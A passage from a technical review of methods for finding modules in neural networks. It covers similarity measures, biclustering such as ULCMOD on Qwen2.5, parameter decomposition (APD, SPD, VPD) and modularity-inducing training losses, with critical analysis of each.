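Two quite different partitions can have nearly the same Q, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the similarities differ. Lange and colleagues therefore also took the best partition for one measure and computed its Q on the similarities from another. The −0.5 in the example is a Q computed this way. The results mostly confirmed the split between the families.

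The agreement within each family is weaker evidence than it looks. The downstream measures agreed about as well in untrained networks, so training can't be the explanation. Part of the reason may be mathematical. In a ReLU network with the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the Hessian for one input works out as

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}=\sum_c p_c\,a_{ci}a_{cj}-\Big(\sum_c p_c\,a_{ci}\Big)\Big(\sum_c p_c\,a_{cj}\Big)$$

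where $a_{ci}$ is the effect of neuron $i$ on the score for class $c$, and $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. The correct class doesn't appear in the formula. An untrained network gives all ten classes roughly equal probabilities, and the first term is then a tenth of the last-layer sensitivity. The second term only removes effects that raise all the scores together. So the two downstream measures are close relatives to begin with, and their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

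The upstream measures, by contrast, began to agree with each other only with training, and they agreed little in networks with little regularisation. Training also slightly increased agreement between the two families. Digit recognition may not have a modular solution, and Lange and colleagues think it plausible that the families would agree better in larger models on more structured tasks.

### Two meanings of function

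Because the families disagree, choosing a measure means choosing whether a neuron's "function" is what it detects (the upstream view) or what it does to the answer (the downstream view). In the example, a researcher should group A with B to find where the network detects loops, but A with C to stop it from answering 9. Watanabe and colleagues' earlier method compared both incoming and outgoing weights, so its communities could be a compromise between two different partitions.

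Looking only at neurons' activity, or only at their effect on the output, can miss something. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) compared two small networks that classify digits as even or odd, one of which had previously learned to tell all ten digits apart. The networks' answers showed little difference, but the pretrained network's last layer grouped images of the same digit much more distinctly.

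A pattern of activity among neurons need not play any part in the network's answer. Vu and colleagues note that clustering the raw pixels of digit images already separates the digits to some extent, before the network has computed anything. They also found neurons that carry important information about how a prediction arises but have low average activity, so a search for the most active neurons would overlook them. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues respond to this kind of problem by decomposing hidden neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activity.

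### Grouping neurons and inputs together

A similarity averaged over all inputs can also hide what happens on a few of them. Suppose two neurons in a language model vary independently, except that both jump by three standard deviations on texts about chess, which make up 1% of the data. Their correlation over all texts is only about 0.08, even though their activations on the chess texts make it obvious that both respond to the same thing.

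The solution is to group the inputs as well, which is called biclustering or co-clustering. The neurons form the rows of a table and the inputs form the columns, and an algorithm searches for blocks in which a set of neurons is unusually active on a set of inputs. The inputs in a block define its topic, so nobody has to choose the topics beforehand. Some biclustering methods do use class labels. *Enhanced perceptrons using contrastive biclusters* (2016) distinguishes conventional biclustering, which ignores class labels, from discriminative biclustering, which looks for blocks specific to one class, such as genes that are active together in normal tissue but not in cancerous tissue.

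*Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons* (Lu and Ester, 2019) was an early application of biclustering to neural networks. It groups the entries in a table of attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron in a hidden layer contributed to the network's prediction for each input. In a summary of the project, Lu lists several ways to compute the scores, including guided back-propagation and DeepLIFT, which trace a prediction back through the network. The modules were very sparse, and the inputs in each one shared clear visual or other feature patterns even though the grouping used no labels. Lu and Ester also report that ablation showed the modules to be critical for telling inputs apart. Because the scores measure contributions to a prediction, this is a downstream method, and in a classifier the classes still influence the scores.

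### ULCMOD

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, scaled up joint grouping to whole language models with a method called ULCMOD. They applied it to three openly available Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. ULCMOD groups the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers. A module can include neurons from any depth, whereas Lange and colleagues grouped each layer separately.

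The method first builds an activation matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry starts as the neuron's average absolute activation over all the tokens in the text. ULCMOD then subtracts the neuron's mean over all texts and divides by its standard deviation, which removes differences in scale between neurons. An entry of 1 means the neuron is one standard deviation more active on that text than its average. Each row averages 0, so a block chosen at random should average about 0.

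A module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$. Each neuron and each text belongs to exactly one of the $K$ modules. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that captures the main function of each neuron, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. The quantity to maximise is the product of two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\cdot B,\qquad \xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

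The first score, $\xi$, is the average entry inside the modules' blocks. Maximising it alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The balance score $B$ is meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of the block sizes, where a block's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Even a single tiny module lowers $B$ sharply.

Checking every partition is impossible, so Yu and colleagues use a search called IterD, which changes one assignment at a time.

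1. Start from a random partition or from the result of a simple method such as k-means.
2. Keep the texts where they are and go through the neurons one by one. Compute $\mathcal{L}$ with the neuron in each of the $K$ modules, and move it to the best one before going on to the next neuron.
3. Keep the neurons where they are and do the same for the texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round changes nothing.

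No move lowers $\mathcal{L}$. The search can still end at a partition that no single move improves, even if a much better one exists.

### How the balance score shapes the modules

If four neurons and four texts are split into two modules with two neurons and two texts each, both blocks have size 4, so $B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4$. If one module has three neurons and three texts and the other has one of each, the blocks have sizes 9 and 1, so $B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8$. The uneven split gets a higher $\mathcal{L}$ only if its average activation is more than $4/1.8 \approx 2.2$ times as high. The objective therefore favours modules of equal size whether or not the network has them.

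This can produce a wrong partition even when the structure is clear. In the following matrix, neurons 1 to 3 are active on texts 1 to 3, and neuron 4 is active on text 4. Each row has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as the method requires.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.58&0.58&-1.73\\0.58&0.58&0.58&-1.73\\0.58&0.58&0.58&-1.73\\-0.58&-0.58&-0.58&1.73\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose IterD starts from the obvious partition, which has $\xi = 0.69$ and $B = 1.8$, so $\mathcal{L} = 1.25$. Moving neuron 1 into the module with neuron 4 and text 4 lowers $\xi$ to 0.43, but the blocks now have sizes 6 and 2, which raises $B$ to 3. $\mathcal{L}$ rises to 1.30, so IterD makes the move. No single move then improves the score, and the search stops with neuron 1 assigned to the only text on which it is inactive. The score favors the same kind of move in a matrix with thousands of neurons and texts in these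 proportions, because the effect depends on relative sizes.

### Results on Qwen2.5

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods, using 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. These are the results for the 3-billion-weight model with ten modules. $B$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are in millions, and the last column gives the results of a separate test of how well the modules predict a text's topic.

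| Method | $\xi$ | $B$ | $\mathcal{L}$ | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 0.784 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 74.3% |
| K-means | 0.747 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 69.1% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.570 | 21.7 | 12.4 | 64.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.624 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 72.6% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.631 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 69.6% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.219 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 49.1% |

IterD's objective is 61% higher than that of k-means, but its average activation is only 5% higher. Most of the gain comes from balance, which is 54% higher. IterD's lead on the objective is unsurprising, because none of the other methods was designed to optimise it and IterD can even start from the k-means result and improve on it. It is more informative that IterD also had 5% to 14% higher average activation than k-means for every model and every number of modules, which shows that its blocks were somewhat denser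 as well as more even.

The balance scores suggest that the modules were close to equal in size. If modules are equal, having four times as many leaves each with a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the texts, so $B$ falls by a factor of 16. In the 3-billion-weight model, $B$ fell from 106.8 with five modules to 6.6 with twenty, a factor of about 16.2. The equal sizes could reflect how the model is organised, but the objective would push the modules towards equal sizes anyway.

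Yu and colleagues also show a heat map, for the largest model, of the average activation of each module's neurons on each module's texts. The values are high where neurons and texts come from the same module and low elsewhere. But the search maximises these values, so it would probably find some blocks of high values even in noise. A suitable null model would shuffle each neuron's activations across the texts and rerun the search, for the same reason that Filan and colleagues reclustered each shuffled network. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison.

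The topic test depends less on the objective. For each text, they averaged the activation of each module's neurons, which gives one number per module. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers which of seven topics the text was about: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics or writing. Guessing would give about 14% accuracy. With ten modules, IterD reached 74.3% on 1,400 texts that it had not used to form the modules. This is only 1.7 points higher than agglomerative clustering, and each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 1.2 points. The gap was larger with 15 modules, where IterD reached 81.7% and the best alternative reached 77.5%.

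These accuracies show that the modules' activity carries information about topics, but not that the model uses the modules to handle those topics, just as clusters in raw pixels don't show how a network classifies digits. The activation matrix only records information upstream of the output, and Yu and colleagues did not switch off any module to see how the output changed. The test also lacks a baseline that groups neurons at random, which would show how much topic information the averages of any ten groups contain.

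Yu and colleagues also used topic labels to select the data before the search began. According to the supplement, they kept only texts that clearly belonged to exactly one of the seven categories, then took 1,200 from each. IterD did not use the labels, but the selection excluded texts that could blur the boundaries between topics, such as those mixing coding with mathematics, and it made the categories equal in size. Such data is especially favourable to an objective that rewards separate blocks of equal size. In an ordinary collection of text, some topics are far more common than others, and the same objective could split a common topic across modules or fill out a rare topic's module with unrelated neurons.

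## Splitting the weights into separately removable parts

Sorting whole neurons or attention heads into groups works well only if each one does mostly one job. In practice, they often do several, and a single job can be spread across many neurons, heads and layers.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with 50 ReLU neurons. It receives 100 numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at a time, and has to output $x+\text{ReLU}(x)$ for each number $x$, so it must compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The trained network had a lower error than it would have had if each neuron computed one function and the other 50 functions were left uncomputed, apparently because it used several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. Since 50 neurons can't be divided into 100 modules, a method that assigns each neuron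 to one module can't separate these functions, however good its grouping signal.

Language models may have the same problem on a larger scale. Braun and colleagues give the example of a model that uses neurons scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. A neuron-by-neuron description of the model would be accurate but very long, and the neurons that store this fact would also appear in descriptions of many other tasks. Braun and colleagues therefore propose dividing up the weights instead.

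### Writing the weights as a sum

Take a layer that squeezes three inputs into two neurons, with one row per neuron and one column per input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-1\\0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both neurons respond to input 3, and each also responds to one other input, so grouping the neurons can't separate the three inputs. The three matrices on the right do separate them. When only input 3 is non-zero, the first two matrices multiply zeros, so removing them doesn't change the output. Each matrix is a rank-one piece, the product of one column and one row. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into such pieces, would find only two here, because it never gives more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

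Parameter decomposition applies this idea to a whole network. It splits the weights into parts and trains them to meet three conditions. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part must be simple. Without the last condition, a single part containing all the weights would satisfy the other two.

Roughly speaking, the network needs a part on a given input if removing that part changes the output. The method compares the new output with the original network's output on the same input, so it requires no labels and suits next-word prediction as well as classification. The results still depend on the choice of inputs, since a part that handles French would seem useless on English text.

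Comparing outputs also avoids most of the rescaling problem that affects grouping by weights. If someone rescales a neuron and changes the parts in the same way, every output stays the same, so the network needs the same parts as before.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each part, or component, is a complete set of weights for the network, although many of those weights may be zero. Training repeats three steps.

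1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when one starts to shrink the component.
2. Add up the $k$ components with the highest estimates and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original one. At the same time, penalise any difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights, and penalise components that have a high rank or span many layers.

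They tested APD on toy networks whose parts they could work out themselves. One network squeezed five inputs into two neurons, much like the example above, so the correct components were its five columns. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In the network with 100 functions, APD found a component for each function, though some components also partly computed a second one.

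APD was impractical for much larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. The researcher also has to choose $k$, which requires knowing in advance how many components a typical input needs.

Gradients can also mislead, because they measure only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a component adds 3 to a quantity that would otherwise be 0, and the output is that quantity capped at 1. Shrinking the component slightly leaves the output at 1, so its gradient is zero and APD would treat it as irrelevant, even though removing it would change the output from 1 to 0.

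Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) used gradients differently in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. For each input, they computed the gradient of the difference between the network's output and a baseline output. They then looked for a set of low-rank directions in the weights such that a weighted sum of a few of them could reconstruct each gradient. This method doesn't need labels either, but it shares APD's weakness. A direction that matters for small changes may not be removable altogether.

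### Random removal instead of gradients

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, a method that actually removes parts of the weights instead of relying on gradients. It saves memory by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers, one for each row and each column. However, a job involving several matrices is split across several subcomponents, which someone has to join into a component afterwards.

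SPD replaces $k$ with causal importance, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It specifies how far the subcomponent can be shrunk without affecting the output. At 0 the subcomponent can be removed entirely, at 0.95 it can be shrunk by up to 5%, and at 1 it cannot be shrunk at all. A very small network attached to each subcomponent predicts $g$ from how strongly the input activates that subcomponent.

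To check these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the mask lies between $g$ and 1. SPD runs the network with the masked weights and penalises any difference from the original output. A second penalty pushes every $g$ towards 0. If the output doesn't depend on a subcomponent, its $g$ can fall to 0 without increasing the first penalty. Otherwise, a low $g$ allows masks that change the output, and the first penalty pushes $g$ back up.

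SPD recovered the five columns of the first toy network with the right directions and lengths within 1%. It also succeeded where APD had failed, on a version with an extra layer that passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. SPD used five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the extra layer, the fewest that can sum to that layer's matrix.

The network with 100 functions is a less convincing test because Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer to expect. APD had split the network's second weight matrix into about 100 components, one per function, and Braun and colleagues had counted this as correct. SPD split the same matrix into 50 subcomponents that are all active together, which makes them a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a poor choice of $k$, and they may well be correct.

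It is also unclear how well this toy network represents larger ones. It was meant to resemble networks that perform computation in superposition, meaning they can compute more functions than they have neurons because few functions are active at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might work differently but couldn't settle the question. In *Compressed Computation Is (Probably) Not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) take the view that it probably does work differently.

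In toy networks with two or three layers, SPD's results varied with the random starting point. The same group found more serious problems when they tried SPD on language models, and they attribute these problems mainly to the random masks.

### Why parts must be removable in every combination

SPD's masks are meant to ensure that one can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, not just all at once, and either wholly or partly, without changing the output.

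Suppose a network's output is 5 plus the contributions of two parts, A and B, which contribute +1 and −1. If we multiply these contributions by masks $a$ and $b$, the output is $5+a-b$.

| What is removed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | −1 |
| B only | 6 | +1 |

Testing only the removal of both parts together would suggest that neither is needed. Under the stricter condition, the output is certain to stay at 5 only if both parts have a causal importance of 1. Marking only A as needed, for example, fixes $a$ at 1 but lets $b$ take any value from 0 to 1, so the output could be anywhere from 5 to 6.

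This condition can count two parts as needed even though they have no effect together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) justifies it with a deliberately absurd decomposition. Each text in a dataset gets its own part, which makes the network give its original output on that text and is marked as needed only there. A leftover part, marked as never needed, makes all the parts sum to the original weights. Removing all the unneeded parts at once reproduces every output perfectly, but the decomposition is just a lookup table and doesn't explain how the network works. Removing only some of them reveals the problem, because the remaining parts made for other texts interfere with the output.

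The condition also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If parts 1 to 5 are enough for one sentence and parts 4 to 8 are enough for another, then parts 1 to 8 must be enough for both, because the combined list only adds unnecessary parts to each sentence's own list. The condition should also prevent a method from splitting one real part into many narrow ones.

The masks test whether the parts marked as needed are sufficient, whichever other parts are left in, so causal importance still differs from necessity in the sense defined earlier. When A and B can each do a job alone, neither is necessary, but marking A as needed and B as unneeded passes the test because A is present in every permitted combination. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged this difference in the SPD paper, noting that some networks compensate when they lose a part. Choosing A over B is arbitrary,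 so two runs of the method could mark different parts as needed.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Trying every combination of masks is impossible, and random masks rarely come close to the worst one. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift the output by 0.001, half of them up and half down, so that they cancel out. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, but removing only the 5,000 that push it up changes it by 5.

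The method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful masks. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W^l=\sum_c \vec U^l_c\,(\vec V^l_c)^\top+\Delta^l$$

where $l$ numbers the matrices and $c$ numbers the subcomponents of each one. The row $(\vec V^l_c)^\top$ determines what a subcomponent responds to, and the column $\vec U^l_c$ determines what it passes on. The leftover $\Delta^l$ ensures that the sum is exact. The masked matrix is

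$$W'^l=\sum_c m^l_c\,\vec U^l_c\,(\vec V^l_c)^\top+m^l_\Delta\,\Delta^l,\qquad m^l_c=g^l_c+(1-g^l_c)\,r^l_c$$

The causal importance of the leftover is always 0, so its mask $m^l_\Delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1. A language model needs different subcomponents for different words, so every position in the text has its own importances and masked matrices.

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importances together on a loss with five terms. In the table, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original network and those of the masked one. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. The term $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for one subcomponent over all $n$ token positions in a batch, and $N$ is the number of weights being decomposed.

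| Term | Formula | Weighting | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | $D(f(W),f(W'))$ with the most harmful $r$ found | 0.5 | changes in the output under bad combinations |
| Random reconstruction | $D(f(W),f(W'))$ with random $r$ | 0.5 | changes in the output under typical combinations |
| Importance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c$ | 0.0002 | needing many subcomponents at once |
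| Frequency | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ | 0.0001 | subcomponents that the network needs often |
| Leftover | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}(\Delta^l_{ij})^2$ | 10,000,000 | subcomponents that don't add up to the weights |

The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. High powers make early training easier, while low powers bring $g^p$ closer to a count of the subcomponents with an importance above zero.

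Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of single subcomponents doing two unrelated jobs, which the frequency term discourages. Suppose the network needs a subcomponent at two positions for one job and at two other positions for another, always with an importance of 1. Splitting it into two subcomponents leaves the importance term at 4 (before dividing by $n$) but lowers the frequency term from $4\log_2 5\approx 9.3$ to $2\times 2\log_2 3\approx 6.3$, so training now favours the split. They give an argument from information theory for the logarithm but say that they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

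To find harmful masks, an adversary starts from some values of $r$ and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the divergence. Because starting afresh for every batch would be slow, during training the adversary keeps its values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step.

A single network predicts all the causal importances. It takes as input the original model's activations in every layer and at every position, including later words that the original model doesn't yet have access to. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model in the main experiment. A predictor of that size could in principle encode the right answer in its choice of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it could easily get almost perfect outputs this way if training used the importances themselves as masks. The random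 and adversarial masks make this much harder, because the predictor sets only the lower limit of each mask.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of which lie outside the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. They left those tables whole and split the 24 other matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use after training, defined as having an average importance above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use, had an importance above zero.

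They then measured how well the model predicts new text under different masks, leaving out $\Delta^l$ throughout. The last column shows how much of its training run the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
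| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model. The remaining rows show how well the model works without the subcomponents marked as unneeded, and the effect looks much smaller on one measure than on the other. A loss of 2.71 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7% (as a geometric mean), and at 3.02 this falls to 4.9%. Because even small improvements late in training take a great deal of computation, a model with a loss of 3.02 is only as good as the original was after 8% of its training.

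The loss is lower with random masks than when only the needed subcomponents remain, probably because random masks leave the unneeded ones at half strength on average. If so, those subcomponents contribute something, though each may contribute very little.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. Substituting its output for one layer of GPT-4 recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. VPD's 8% to 27% is for a whole model, which is harder to replace than one layer, but the model is tiny. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the measure may not be comparable across models.

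They also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation using a few active features at a time. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. But VPD learns to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to match the output of each layer. In further tests with a range of training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it still handled tests that differed from the training objective better than the transcoders did.

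### Jobs that span several attention heads

The decomposition also suggests that heads may be the wrong unit for some jobs. In the second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, but other heads also pay it considerable attention. A researcher who groups heads would treat the first head as the unit for this job and leave out the others.

Attention depends on how well a query from one position matches a key from another, and separate matrices produce the queries and keys. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that the model needs at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. They interact most strongly at short distances, in the previous-token head and in other heads. This suggests that the heads share a single mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

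Bushnaq and colleagues found no query or key subcomponent confined to one head. They consider this only weak evidence of shared computation. A subcomponent covers all the heads in a layer by default, and none of the five loss terms encourages it to use only one.

### How much robustness is enough

The results are much worse with adversarial masks than with random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues let a new adversary choose the masks for a batch of 128 texts and measured how far the predictions diverged from the original model's.

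| Adversary's steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text is poor but not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, its predictions are worse than those of a model that ignores the text and gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The adversary does this damage by weakening only the leftover and those subcomponents that VPD has marked as unneeded.

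Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable. In a network with more circuits than neurons, the inactive circuits cause slight interference. In the example with 10,000 tiny contributions, one would like to say that the network isn't really using any of them, but an all-powerful adversary could still cause a large change by removing only those that push the output up. VPD would then have to mark thousands of subcomponents as needed on every input, and would no longer give a short description of what the network is doing.

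The adversary in the test has to apply the same choice of $r$ to every text in the batch. This is meant to favor masks that cause damage on many texts, which point to a systematic flaw in the decomposition, over masks that exploit the noise on one particular text. For example, if someone removes the subcomponents that a model needs only for biology, the model should behave as before on all other subjects. A flaw that affects many texts could prevent this. The removal is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, only that text would suffer.

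They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when studying or editing the model, on the inputs those people care about.

This is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't explain away the collapse at 160 steps. The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 texts, so noise specific to one text can't account for a failure of that size. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition and think substantially more robustness is achievable. They are also unsure whether the current one is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model, and that goal is the main reason for insisting on every combination.

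### Other limitations

Knowing which weights a model needs doesn't explain what it computes with them. The subcomponents interact when their outputs pass through the neurons' non-linear functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of these interactions. They mapped how strongly some subcomponents influence others on particular inputs, but the map isn't enough to calculate the model's output. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is. They substitute low rank and infrequent use, but some complicated parts may score well on both.

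Working with rank-one pieces can make the test too strict. If two pieces belong to one mechanism, it should be enough that they can be removed together, but VPD also requires that each can be removed separately. The pieces are joined only after training, so the adversary can't take the grouping into account.

In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the parts are useful for editing a model. They found a subcomponent that the model needs when it completes emoticons, and changed the subcomponent's output so that the model would write "o" after a colon. The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. Trained on 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit. Trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects on nearby words but more on text in general. They say they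 picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it, so other edits may well be harder.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who developed the methods. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote the APD, SPD and VPD papers. Christensen, who did not co-write any of them, applied SPD to small transformers in 2025. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, Christensen identified induction heads in a toy transformer and decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small. Christensen did not decompose a whole language model or test the results against adversarial masks.

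## Training a network so that modules form

The methods described so far search a trained network for modules that may not exist. Researchers can instead train the network so that modules form, usually by adding a term to the loss that rewards some kind of separation.

*Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced an early version called brain-inspired modular training. Every neuron has a position in space, and the loss penalizes longer connections more. The penalty is lowest when strongly connected neurons sit close together. Gradual changes to the weights can't move a neuron, so the method also swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, whenever this lowers the penalty. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applies the method to recurrent networks, explains that without swaps, a network that already performs well with long connections would keep them.

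Noise can have a similar effect. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), each neuron's output is noisy, and the noise grows with the neuron's activity. Networks of non-linear neurons that had to solve several independent problems at once developed a separate block of connections for each problem, but not when the noise had a fixed size.

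### A loss that rewards clusterability

Neither of these methods specifies in advance which neurons belong together. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, do specify it. (This is the latest version of their paper on how modular ordinary networks are, under a new title.) They add clusterability, the share of squared weight that lies inside modules, to the usual cross-entropy loss:

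$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\sum_l C_l$$

Here $C_l$ is the clusterability of weight matrix $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure. Before training, they divide each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. In a layer of 64 neurons, for example, neurons 1 to 16 form the first module and neurons 17 to 32 the second. They call the choice of four arbitrary.

The effect on a single weight $w$ follows from the definition of $C$. If the squared weights in the matrix add up to $S$, then

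$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}=\frac{2w(1-C)}{S}\ \text{inside a module},\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}=-\frac{2wC}{S}\ \text{between modules.}$$

In the four-by-four matrix used earlier, $C$ is 0.8 and $S$ is 40. The gradient is 0.02 for each inside weight of 2 and −0.04 for each outside weight of 1. Training therefore strengthens connections inside modules and weakens those between them, regardless of what the connections do. A connection between modules remains only if losing it would raise the cross-entropy enough to outweigh this pressure.

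Arbitrary blocks can become modules because the numbering of neurons in a layer has no meaning. Swapping neurons 3 and 40, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Before training, the weights are random, so neurons 1 to 16 have no more in common than any other 16 neurons, and any block can develop any role. The researcher sets the boundaries, and training organizes the network's function within them. Golechha and colleagues also tried starting from clusters that an algorithm had found. These were slightly more modular at first, but the advantage disappeared during training.

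High clusterability after such training is therefore not evidence that a task has four parts or that its parts are equal in size. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-70m with different numbers of modules, and it could be divided almost cleanly in each case: clusterability reached 0.983 with two modules, 0.966 with four and 0.946 with eight.

Fine-tuning is also harder, because the neurons of a trained model already serve particular functions and are no longer interchangeable. The arbitrary boundaries then cut across existing computations, which fine-tuning has to rearrange or abandon. The boundaries also apply to one matrix at a time, so the researcher has to line up the blocks from each matrix to the next for a module to run through several layers.

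### What the resulting modules do

Golechha and colleagues trained a small image classifier with four modules on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They tested whether each module was sufficient for recognising a class by switching off the other three, and whether it was necessary by switching off that module alone. One module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another could recognise most ships on its own and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. The full network classified more than 95% of each class correctly. That is high for a network with one convolutional layer, so the accuracy may have been measured on training images.

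Golechha and colleagues also cut an ordinarily trained classifier into the same kind of arbitrary blocks, and those blocks specialised by class too, so these results are less of a success than they appear. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), had reported that modular training produces clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the classes. Golechha withdrew its preprint in July 2025. The longer paper, revised the same month, now concludes that modular training does not increase specialisation, and its new title omits the claim that such training aids interpretability.

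The loss separates neurons without using labels, but this test evaluates the modules by class. It could miss modules that specialise in features shared across classes, such as one for texture and another for outline.

Modular training seemed to make circuits smaller. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that didn't affect the network's performance on that class and called the remaining ones its circuit. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more weights on average, so the modular network's were about 38% smaller.

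They argue that the loss probably didn't cause this reduction directly by removing connections, because they count only 1,024 connections between modules, or 0.37% of the network's 271,424 weights. But a 64-by-64 matrix with four equal modules has 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 connections *inside* modules and 3,072 between them. The whole network is also the wrong comparison, since about 262,000 of its weights are in the matrix that takes the convolutional layer's output as input. If a class's circuit contains only a few thousand weights, losing some of those 3,072 connections could explain much of the reduction.

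Golechha and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect simpler networks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so four small modules have room for far fewer features than one large layer. The argument holds only if each feature stays inside one module, but the loss restricts connections, and a feature could still consist of activity in several modules.

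### Language models trained with the same loss

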